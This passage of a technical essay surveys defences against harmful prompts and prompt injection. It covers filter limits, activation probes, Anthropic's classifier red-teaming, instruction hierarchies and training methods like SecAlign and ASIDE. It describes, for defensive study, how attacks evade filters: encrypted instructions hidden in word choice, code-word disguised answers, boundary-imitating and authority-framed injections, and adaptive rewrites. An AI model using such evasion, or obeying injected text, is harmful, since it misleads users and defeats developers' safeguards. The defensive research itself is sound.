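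For detection, 128-word pieces had the best average F1 score at most input lengths, and 256-word pieces had the best at 32,768 words, but the differences were small. At 32,768 words, 512-word pieces scored 77.5 with a false positive rate of 35%, while 128-word pieces scored 77.4 with a false positive rate of 58%. A developer whose users are mostly honest should therefore start with 512-word pieces.

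### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A guard fast enough to read everything has much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues, whose proof about fast filters came up earlier, show how this difference can make a guard fail even on text short enough to fit in its window.

Their main theorem is that for any source *G* of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a second source *G′*, about as fast as *G*, and a model *M′* that produces harmful output in response to prompts from *G′*. No filter that runs significantly faster than *M′* can tell the two sources' prompts apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

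In the standard puzzle, the creator multiplies two secret primes to get *n*, picks a random number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r* to the power 2^*t* is divided by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do *t* squarings in a row. The creator can get the answer quickly by using the primes to replace the huge exponent with a far smaller one. If the model can run a billion steps per prompt and the filter only a million, the model can solve a puzzle of 100 million squarings but the filter can't. Parallel scoring wouldn't help the filter, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

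The proof uses the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. *G′* then writes a prompt as *G* would, except that the puzzle and the encrypted text determine the word choices *G* would make at random. To a filter that can't solve the puzzle, these choices look random, so the prompt looks like any other from *G*. *M′* recovers the puzzle and the encrypted text from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

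*M′* is an artificial model designed to do all this, and a normal assistant does not search a customer's choice of words for encrypted data. Ball and colleagues respond that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. Such cases are a reason for caution, but they don't make this weakness likely in a commercial model.

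The assumption could also fail because the standard puzzle depends on *n* being hard to factor, and a large quantum computer could factor it quickly. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles on a different problem that may resist quantum computers.

Three further results cover filters with more computing power than the model. In the first two, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use, and the filter fails as long as it can't break the encryption. In the third, a filter on answers can also fail when an answer counts as harmful according to a rule that the filter can't consult. The shop's output filter is in a better position because it can have the staff notes and compare each answer with them.

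The main theorem would not apply to a guard as powerful as the model, so a developer could use one. Ball and colleagues object that such a guard could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make sure the guard was safe. The first objection is weak in practice, because two checks can catch more than a single check can, even if the same model performs both. The second is harder to answer, because a text that misleads the model may mislead an equally capable guard in the same way.

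*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) looked for a similar limit in experiments. Its filters could query a model 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt, and some harmful output remained for every model tested. However, the filters scored risk mainly with simple word-based measures, so the remaining harm may be due more to weak filters than to any basic limit.

The theorems of Ball and colleagues apply only to filters that work from outside the model. In the main proof, a developer may query *M′* while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it screens a live prompt. By the time *M′* acts on the hidden instruction, it has solved the puzzle and decrypted the text, so a classifier could in principle find the instruction in the model's activations without solving the puzzle itself.

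## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes as it processes text. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, that reflects both the token and the text before it. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. Other probes first pass the numbers through a small neural network.

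### Why a probe costs so little

The model already computes its activations to produce an answer, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, estimates this added computation for Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

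A probe also has no context window of its own. It covers everything the main model reads, so a long file doesn't need chunking. When an instruction is split between distant passages, the model's activations may reflect its combined meaning, so a probe can detect the instruction if it was trained to recognise that kind.

The probe still has to turn the activations of up to a million tokens into one decision. Most probes score each token and then combine the scores, a step called pooling. The pooling method largely determines how a probe behaves on long input.

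### Averages, maximums and rolling averages

Suppose a probe gives harmless tokens random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmful passage of 20 tokens has an average score of 5. The table compares three ways of pooling the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ of an *n*-token text, each with a threshold that works well on 100-token prompts.

| Pooling | Formula | Threshold | Passage in 100 tokens | Passage in 900,000 tokens | False alarm on 1,000 harmless tokens | False alarm on 100,000 |
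|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* | 0.5 | 1.0, flagged | 0.0001, missed | Almost never | Almost never |
| Maximum | Largest single score | 4 | About 7, flagged | About 7, flagged | 3% | 96% |
| Maximum of rolling averages | Largest of (*s*₁ + … + *s*₁₀)/10, (*s*₂ + … + *s*₁₁)/10 and so on | 4 | About 5, flagged | About 5, flagged | Almost never | Almost never |

Lowering the threshold would not make the average reliable for detecting the passage. In a 900,000-token input, the passage raises the average by about 0.0001, while the average for harmless text of that length varies by about 0.001 by chance.

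The maximum has the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as a document gets longer. A harmless token scores above 4 only about once in 32,000 tokens, but every token is a separate chance of error. False alarms build up the same way with chunking, but with one chance per chunk instead of one per token.

A rolling average over ten tokens smooths out isolated high scores but stays high for a passage that scores high throughout. Real probes gain less from this than the table suggests, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and harmless text can also score high for ten tokens in a row. A rolling average can also miss a passage much shorter than its window. Five harmful tokens averaging 5, followed by five harmless tokens averaging 0, would have a combined average of only 2.5.

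An attention probe instead learns which tokens matter. It gives each token a relevance score *a* as well as a harm score *s*, and computes a weighted average:

(*e*^*a*₁ · *s*₁ + … + *e*^*a*ₙ · *s*ₙ) / (*e*^*a*₁ + … + *e*^*a*ₙ)

The softmax calculation that dilutes a system prompt's rules can also dilute a harmful passage. If 20 harmful tokens each have a relevance score 5 points above the rest, together they get 97% of the weight in a 100-token prompt but only 0.3% among 900,000 other tokens.

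### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these methods at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell apart from harmless ones because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

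The researchers trained most of the probes on only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually became malicious. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, which they made by surrounding short coding requests with software from public repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

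They also tested three Gemini models as ordinary guards, with a written prompt asking each model to classify the text. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99 | 0.5 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Attention probe | 88 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7 | 14 | 11 | 1.0 |
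| Attention probe switched to maximums after training | 0 | 44 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55 | 0.2 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0.7 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.2 |

The average and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. Taking the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The paper describes attention probes as flagging too many long inputs, but in its results the plain attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks.

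Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts and conversations. To match that 1.2% rate, a guard that split a 900,000-token prompt into 512-token pieces would need a false positive rate of about 0.0007% per piece, if its errors were independent.

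Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Changing the pooling gave similar accuracy without that expense.

The 3% figure depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. When they counted a false alarm as fifty times as bad, the probe flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts, but its miss rate on long attacks rose to 10%. The test also included only a few hundred long attacks, each with its harmful request in one place, so it provides little evidence about how well the probe detects a request split across a document.

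Each probe in the table was also the best of 100 training runs, judged on validation data. The uncertainty is too wide to tell whether the rolling probe is better than the next-best designs. One of those designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. It generated about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling by itself.

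### Attacks written to avoid detection

The rolling probe did much worse when the wording of an attack changed. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, and kept only the stories that still led the model to give a harmful answer. The probe missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard, missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to a defence.

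Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers because attackers can manipulate a model's answers much more easily than its internal activations. The Gemini results give a reason to doubt this, since the rewritten requests got past the probe about twice as often as they got past Flash. Anthropic's probes may be more robust than the Gemini probe because they read every layer instead of one and use different training data.

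Kramár and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that received feedback after each failure. It did no better than an attacker that made the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. That result came from one fairly simple attacker, but it suggests that limiting attempts per user can help even when the filter is imperfect.

### A detector built for short text

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) explains why kNNGuard, another activation-based detector, fails on long text. kNNGuard has no trained weights. It stores the activations of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts, finds the 13 stored examples most similar to a new prompt, and scores the prompt by how many of them are forbidden, giving more weight to closer matches.

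The original version reads activations only at the prompt's last token, so one list of numbers has to represent the whole text. These activations also shift as prompts get longer, whatever the subject, so a long harmless prompt may be far from all the stored examples, which are short. A second part of kNNGuard compares the prompt's meaning with that of the examples using a separate small model, but it reads only the first 256 tokens.

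Averaged over two models, the activation part's ranking score on harmful content was 0.554, barely above chance. Storing a separate set of long examples for long prompts raised it to 0.722. Also reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest results raised it to 0.828. Using only the highest result gave 0.815, so averaging two helped here too.

The same change made the detector worse at another task, checking whether an answer agreed with a source document. Its score on long documents fell from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came last in these prompts, so activations from earlier positions could not contain information about it. Reading more positions therefore helps only if those positions are at or after the relevant text.

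These tests used two small open models and prompts of up to about 6,500 tokens. The harmful prompts were mostly harmful throughout, which makes them easier to detect than a single harmful paragraph in a warranty.

### Separate checks on questions and answers

A probe takes little enough compute to run on all traffic, but its errors make it risky to use alone. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how to combine a check that takes little compute with one that takes more.

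*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Neither was a probe. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The output classifier updated its score with every token, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

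An early version went through more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attempt seemed to succeed because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

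That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for normal use. A later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Checking input and output separately left two gaps. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long input, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Disguising its answers made the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

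The next version of the system therefore used an exchange classifier, which checks the input and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. A reference to "food flavorings" in an answer looks harmless unless the classifier can also see that the question defined the phrase as code for dangerous chemicals. The scattered pieces also become easier to recognise once the model starts putting them together. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

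### How a cascade saves money

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more accurate one. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first stage can have a fairly high false positive rate. If it costs *c*₁ per exchange, passes on a share *p*, and the second stage costs *c*₂, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

Anthropic's first cascade used a small language model that needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed about 10% of traffic to it. With *c*₂ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute saves the most.

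In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small language model. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

The probe reads activations from every layer. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token couldn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, it keeps a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens. When an exchange goes to the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Combining them helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

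The second stage can't catch an attack that the probe misses, because it only receives prompts the probe flags. A developer therefore has to set the first threshold low enough to send nearly every attack to the second stage, and then check how much harmless traffic it also sends. The Gemini researchers instead used two thresholds. Their cascade accepted the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and sent the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the score was in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

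Cunningham and colleagues limited their main probe comparisons to 20,000 tokens, so these comparisons give no direct evidence of how Anthropic's probe handles a million-token input.

### What the red-teaming found

For each version of the system, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers access to a guarded model and eight questions about weapons. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answer. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. An attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the questions.

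| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None in the reward programme, but outside experts found some | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

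Such a programme can miss a universal jailbreak. Participants testing the two-stage system found none in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in the final version after about 1,700 hours, but a similar group of experts might still find one.

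The counts are also too small to rank the versions with confidence. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is not clear evidence of improvement. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and the rewards partway through, and the versions protected different Claude models. The evidence that the probe reduced compute is much stronger than the evidence that it made the system safer.

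The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

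A rate of 0.05% would mean 5 refusals a day at a shop that receives 10,000 messages a day. The shop can't assume it would get the same rate, because these classifiers detect weapons-related requests, and most customers never write anything similar. A classifier for leaked staff notes would have to pick out text that is much more like the shop's ordinary conversations.

### What happens after a flag

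An application can refuse a flagged request, send it to a person, pass it to a weaker model, or stop the answer partway through. Human review suits a refund that can wait an hour, but is too slow for a live chat.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent many flagged requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 has strong hacking abilities, so its filters covered a wide range of requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered a switch to a weaker model, but soon stopped doing so. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

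Anthropic originally planned to silently degrade answers to requests about developing advanced language models. After strong criticism, it announced that it would instead visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and give developers a reason for each flag, according to Fortune (2026). Silent changes would have made an application's failures very hard to diagnose, because developers couldn't have told a deliberately degraded answer from an ordinary mistake.

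Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. Three details matter to an application that handles long input:

- The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A customer can therefore trigger a flag with an attachment they haven't read.
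- The flagged text stays in the conversation. If the user switches back to Fable, the same text may trigger the filter again.
- Developers who use the programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. Otherwise a flagged request returns the ordinary code for success, with a stop reason explaining what happened. Code that looks only for errors could show the customer an empty or unfinished answer.

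If a flag leads Anthropic to block an answer partway through, the developer pays for the input and the text produced so far. For some categories, including biology, Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before any output. It says this is to discourage coordinated attacks on the filters.

Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from what the stronger model knows or can do. It would be a poor response to a suspected leak of staff notes, because the weaker model would receive the same notes and might follow the rule less reliably. The shop could instead remove the notes from the request before any model answers it, or pass the conversation to an employee.

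By late 2026, these filters had become a condition for releasing new models. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Even if a filter's miss rate stays the same, it may become too high as models become more capable, because a single missed request can do more damage.

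### Who can use a probe

Probes need access to the model's activations, which providers of hosted models such as GPT-6, Claude and Gemini normally don't give to outside developers. Providers can run probes on their own models, as Google and Anthropic do, but they choose what the probes detect.

A developer who runs an open model can train a probe for a single rule, such as the shop's rule about staff notes. The shop would need examples of answers that reveal notes and of similar answers that don't, and the Gemini study suggests that a few thousand may be enough to start with. The examples can be short if the probe uses rolling averages, but the tests should include harmless documents that match the length of the longest ones customers send. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the shop would need to retrain and retest it after changing models.

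The shop could also keep using a hosted model and run a smaller open model beside it to supply activations for a probe. The open model would have to process every message and attachment just for the probe, so the shop would lose most of the cost advantage. In effect, the shop would be running a separate guard model, with its own context window and its own errors in interpreting the text.

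## Marking instructions and data apart inside the model

Databases have a problem much like prompt injection, and developers have a reliable solution to it. Suppose the shop's code looks up an order by pasting whatever the customer typed into a database command. A customer who types part of a command instead of an order number can change what the database does. With a parameterised query, the code sends a command with a gap in it, such as "find the order whose number is ?", and sends the customer's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so it only compares the text with stored order numbers, however long the text is.

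A standard language model has no second channel of this kind. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table, so the word "refund" gets the same embedding in the system prompt as in a supplier's file. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues point out in *ASIDE* (2025), the embedding doesn't indicate the token's role, and the model has to infer from context whether to follow the text as an instruction or treat it as data. Researchers have tried to mark that role at several stages, from the wording of the prompt to the model's internal calculations.

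### Delimiters and marked text

The developer can put delimiters, such as a pair of tags, around a customer's file and say in the system prompt that the model should read anything between them but not follow it as an instruction. But in a long file, most of the text is far from either tag. In 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking the text throughout, for example by putting a special character between words or encoding the whole file so it no longer looks like an instruction. One extra token per word would add roughly 3,600 to 4,800 tokens to the 6,000-token warranty used earlier.

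Delimiters are ordinary text, so a file can contain a copy of them. Code can delete exact copies or choose a new random tag for each request, but an imitation may still mislead the model. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured this effect in *IH-Benchmark* by running 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios. In some scenarios, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. In others, a tool result, such as a web page or a support ticket, contained an instruction that the user had not given.

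When the instruction simply came after the tool's real content, models resisted it 75.4% of the time on average. Formatting that imitated a boundary lowered this rate to 69.6%. Wording that acknowledged the real content and then asked the model to switch tasks lowered it further, to 64.0%.

Adding a detailed warning about tool results to the system prompt raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20, but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A developer therefore has to test a warning on the model that will receive it.

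### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank system messages above users' messages, and users' messages above tool results. OpenAI has since added a developer level between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. The model starts with all possible answers, *B*₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. Each role *i* allows a set of answers *Cᵢ*. If some of the remaining answers are in that set, the model keeps only those:

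*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ*

If there are none, the model ignores that role's request and *Bᵢ* stays equal to *Bᵢ*₋₁.

Suppose the shop's rule allows only answers that reveal no staff notes. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the allowed answers are those in French that reveal no notes. If the customer asks for the notes themselves, no answer can satisfy both the rule and the request, so only the rule applies. Read literally, the formula also drops the language requirement when a customer asks for the notes in French, although a sensible refusal would still be in French.

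Guo and colleagues used this rule to train GPT-5 mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good answers. Each task had a simple high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checked whether the model obeyed it. A second model wrote a message that conflicted with the instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 mini, and revised it within a fixed number of attempts, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5 mini improved. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so a model that refused everything would lose reward.

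Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about 12% of those attacks still worked. Scores on difficult science and maths questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chats against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### How often models follow the ranking

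The six models that Geng and colleagues tested in *Control Illusion* followed the system prompt's rule less than half the time when it conflicted with the user's. Their answers rarely mentioned the conflict, with rates from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for the larger Llama model. Mentioning it helped some models. When GPT-4o's answers mentioned the conflict, they followed the user's rule alone in 0.7% of cases but broke both rules in about half.

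Geng and colleagues also put both rules in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. Models followed the rule from the higher-status source more often than they had followed the system prompt. For example, GPT-4o mini had followed the system prompt 42.7% of the time but followed the rule backed by "90% of surveyed experts" 61.5% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 20.3% and 53.2%. A model that always followed one of the two rules, chosen at random, would score about 50%, so these figures are weaker evidence of deference than they look. Claude's rate for the expert-backed rule also varied between 30.8% and 75.6% depending on the order of the rules.

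*LongPIBench* gives more direct evidence that claimed authority matters. Liu and colleagues hid instructions in long email threads and found that Llama 3.1 8B followed them at most 25% of the time with older attack methods, but 70% when the text was presented as coming from someone in authority. In code reviews, the rate rose from at most 34% to 87%. A sentence in a supplier's file could have a similar effect if it were presented as coming from the shop's management.

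Newer models follow the ranking much more often. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which eight of McCauley and colleagues' configurations followed the higher-priority instruction. The third column covers only rules against disclosing information, which are closest to the shop's notes rule.

| Model | System prompt against user | Disclosure rules only | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
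| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 99.3 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 68.5 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 91.3 | 71.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 56.0 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 69.6 |

The rise since *Control Illusion* is partly due to different tests, because many of the newer rules are clear prohibitions rather than competing style preferences. Firm wording also helps. In one comparison, system rules held in 78.3% of conflicts when stated plainly and in 93.2% when added clauses told the model to ignore attempts to override them.

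On average, models refused instructions in tool results to close other customers' support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but refused instructions to misreport the tool's information in only 45.4%. For the shop, a supplier's file may therefore be more likely to make the assistant misstate a warranty than take an obviously improper action.

A high score on fixed tests doesn't show how a model will do against an attacker who adapts. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool tasks with injected instructions, and none of the standard attacks worked. They then trained a small model to rewrite the injected instructions, rewarding it when Luna obeyed, and 36% of its attempts on new goals succeeded. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

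### Structured queries and preference training

StruQ, short for "structured queries", copied the database's solution more closely in 2024. The application puts instructions and data in separate blocks marked by reserved tokens, and code removes those tokens from the data so that a file can't imitate a boundary exactly. Training teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data block. Unlike a database, the model reads both blocks as one sequence.

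SecAlign, a 2025 successor, trains on pairs of answers. Each example contains a user's instruction and a second instruction hidden in the data. The good answer follows the user, and the bad one follows the hidden instruction. If *p* is the model's probability of producing an answer and *p*₀ is its probability before training, the training minimises

−log σ(β[log(*p*(good)/*p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad)/*p*₀(bad))])

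Here σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

Meta later released Meta-SecAlign, a set of models trained with an improved version of the method. Shilov and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3.3 model it came from. The standard InjecAgent attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the original and 5% against Meta-SecAlign. Trained attackers succeeded 99% of the time against the original and 82% against Meta-SecAlign.

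The training also damaged other abilities. Meta-SecAlign answered exam questions as well as the original model when given only the question, but when five worked examples came first, its accuracy on one exam was 16.1%, compared with 56.3% for the original. In three-turn conversations, it often failed to carry out the user's requests after untrusted data had appeared. Shilov and colleagues suspect the cause is training data with only one turn per example. A support assistant with this fault could stop helping a customer who had attached a receipt.

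*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) applies preference training to conflicts between system prompts and user messages. The training examples are deliberately artificial. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. The model learns to treat the system prompt as a function and the user's text as its input, even when that text is an instruction.

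The researchers measured success by dividing a model's score with a conflict by its score without one. On tests unlike the training examples, training on 9,544 such pairs raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the trained models, the kind against which Meta-SecAlign did worst.

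### Rotating the embeddings of data

ASIDE changes the model's first step so that the same token has different embeddings in instructions and in data. It works as follows:

1. The application labels each piece of input as instruction or data. A supplier's file is always data, whatever it contains.
2. The model looks up every token in its usual embedding table.
3. It rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens as they are.
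4. The developer tunes the model on ordinary tasks in this format, so that it learns to use the difference.

In two dimensions, the rotation multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix:

| 0 | −1 |
|---|---|
| **1** | **0** |

This rotation turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (−*x*₂, *x*₁). If "refund" has the embedding (3, 1) as an instruction, it has (−1, 3) as data. Both vectors have length √10, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Rotation also preserves the relations between words. If "payment" is (2, 4) as an instruction, its dot product with "refund", a measure of similarity, is 10. After both words are rotated, "payment" is (−4, 2) and the dot product is still 10. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and ASIDE rotates them two at a time. The rotation matrix is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, and training never changes it.

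Zverev and colleagues tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 everyday tasks, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they tuned ordinary versions with delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either part of the input. The separation score is high when a model carries out the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. These are the scores for four of the models, in percent:

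| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ASIDE | Instructions carried out, ordinary | Instructions carried out, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The other two models also separated instructions from data better, but they carried out a smaller share of instructions. The share fell from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to an unreliable measure, because a separate comparison of answer quality showed no loss for that model.

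On four tests of instructions hidden in data, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1%, and from 45% to 36%. For attacks written directly by users, the success rate fell by about 9 points on two tests and by 3 points on a third, but did not fall on a fourth.

The rotation itself seems to cause much of the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues left the hidden instructions' embeddings unrotated and changed nothing else, the model followed those instructions almost twice as often. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, and did little better than delimiters on average. Of the eight angles Zverev and colleagues tried on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees best separated instructions from data.

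ASIDE did much worse with tools. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, the model completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo and almost none of those in three other benchmarks, because it failed to produce usable tool calls. On this evidence, ASIDE suits a program that summarises files better than a support assistant that has to look up orders.

### Gates on attention

Shilov and colleagues' own method limits how much the model attends to untrusted tokens and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Each attention head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each kind of text. It multiplies that text's attention weights by the gate, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A head that helps the model follow instructions can set its gate for a supplier's file close to 0, while other heads still attend to the file.

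In the earlier toy calculation, a gate of 0.1 on the other tokens changes the rule's weight from e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*) to e⁵ / (e⁵ + 0.1*n*). At 100,000 tokens, the rule's weight rises from 0.15% to 1.5%, the same as if the file were a tenth as long. The gate also offsets some of the dilution, but making the file ten times as long cancels the gain.

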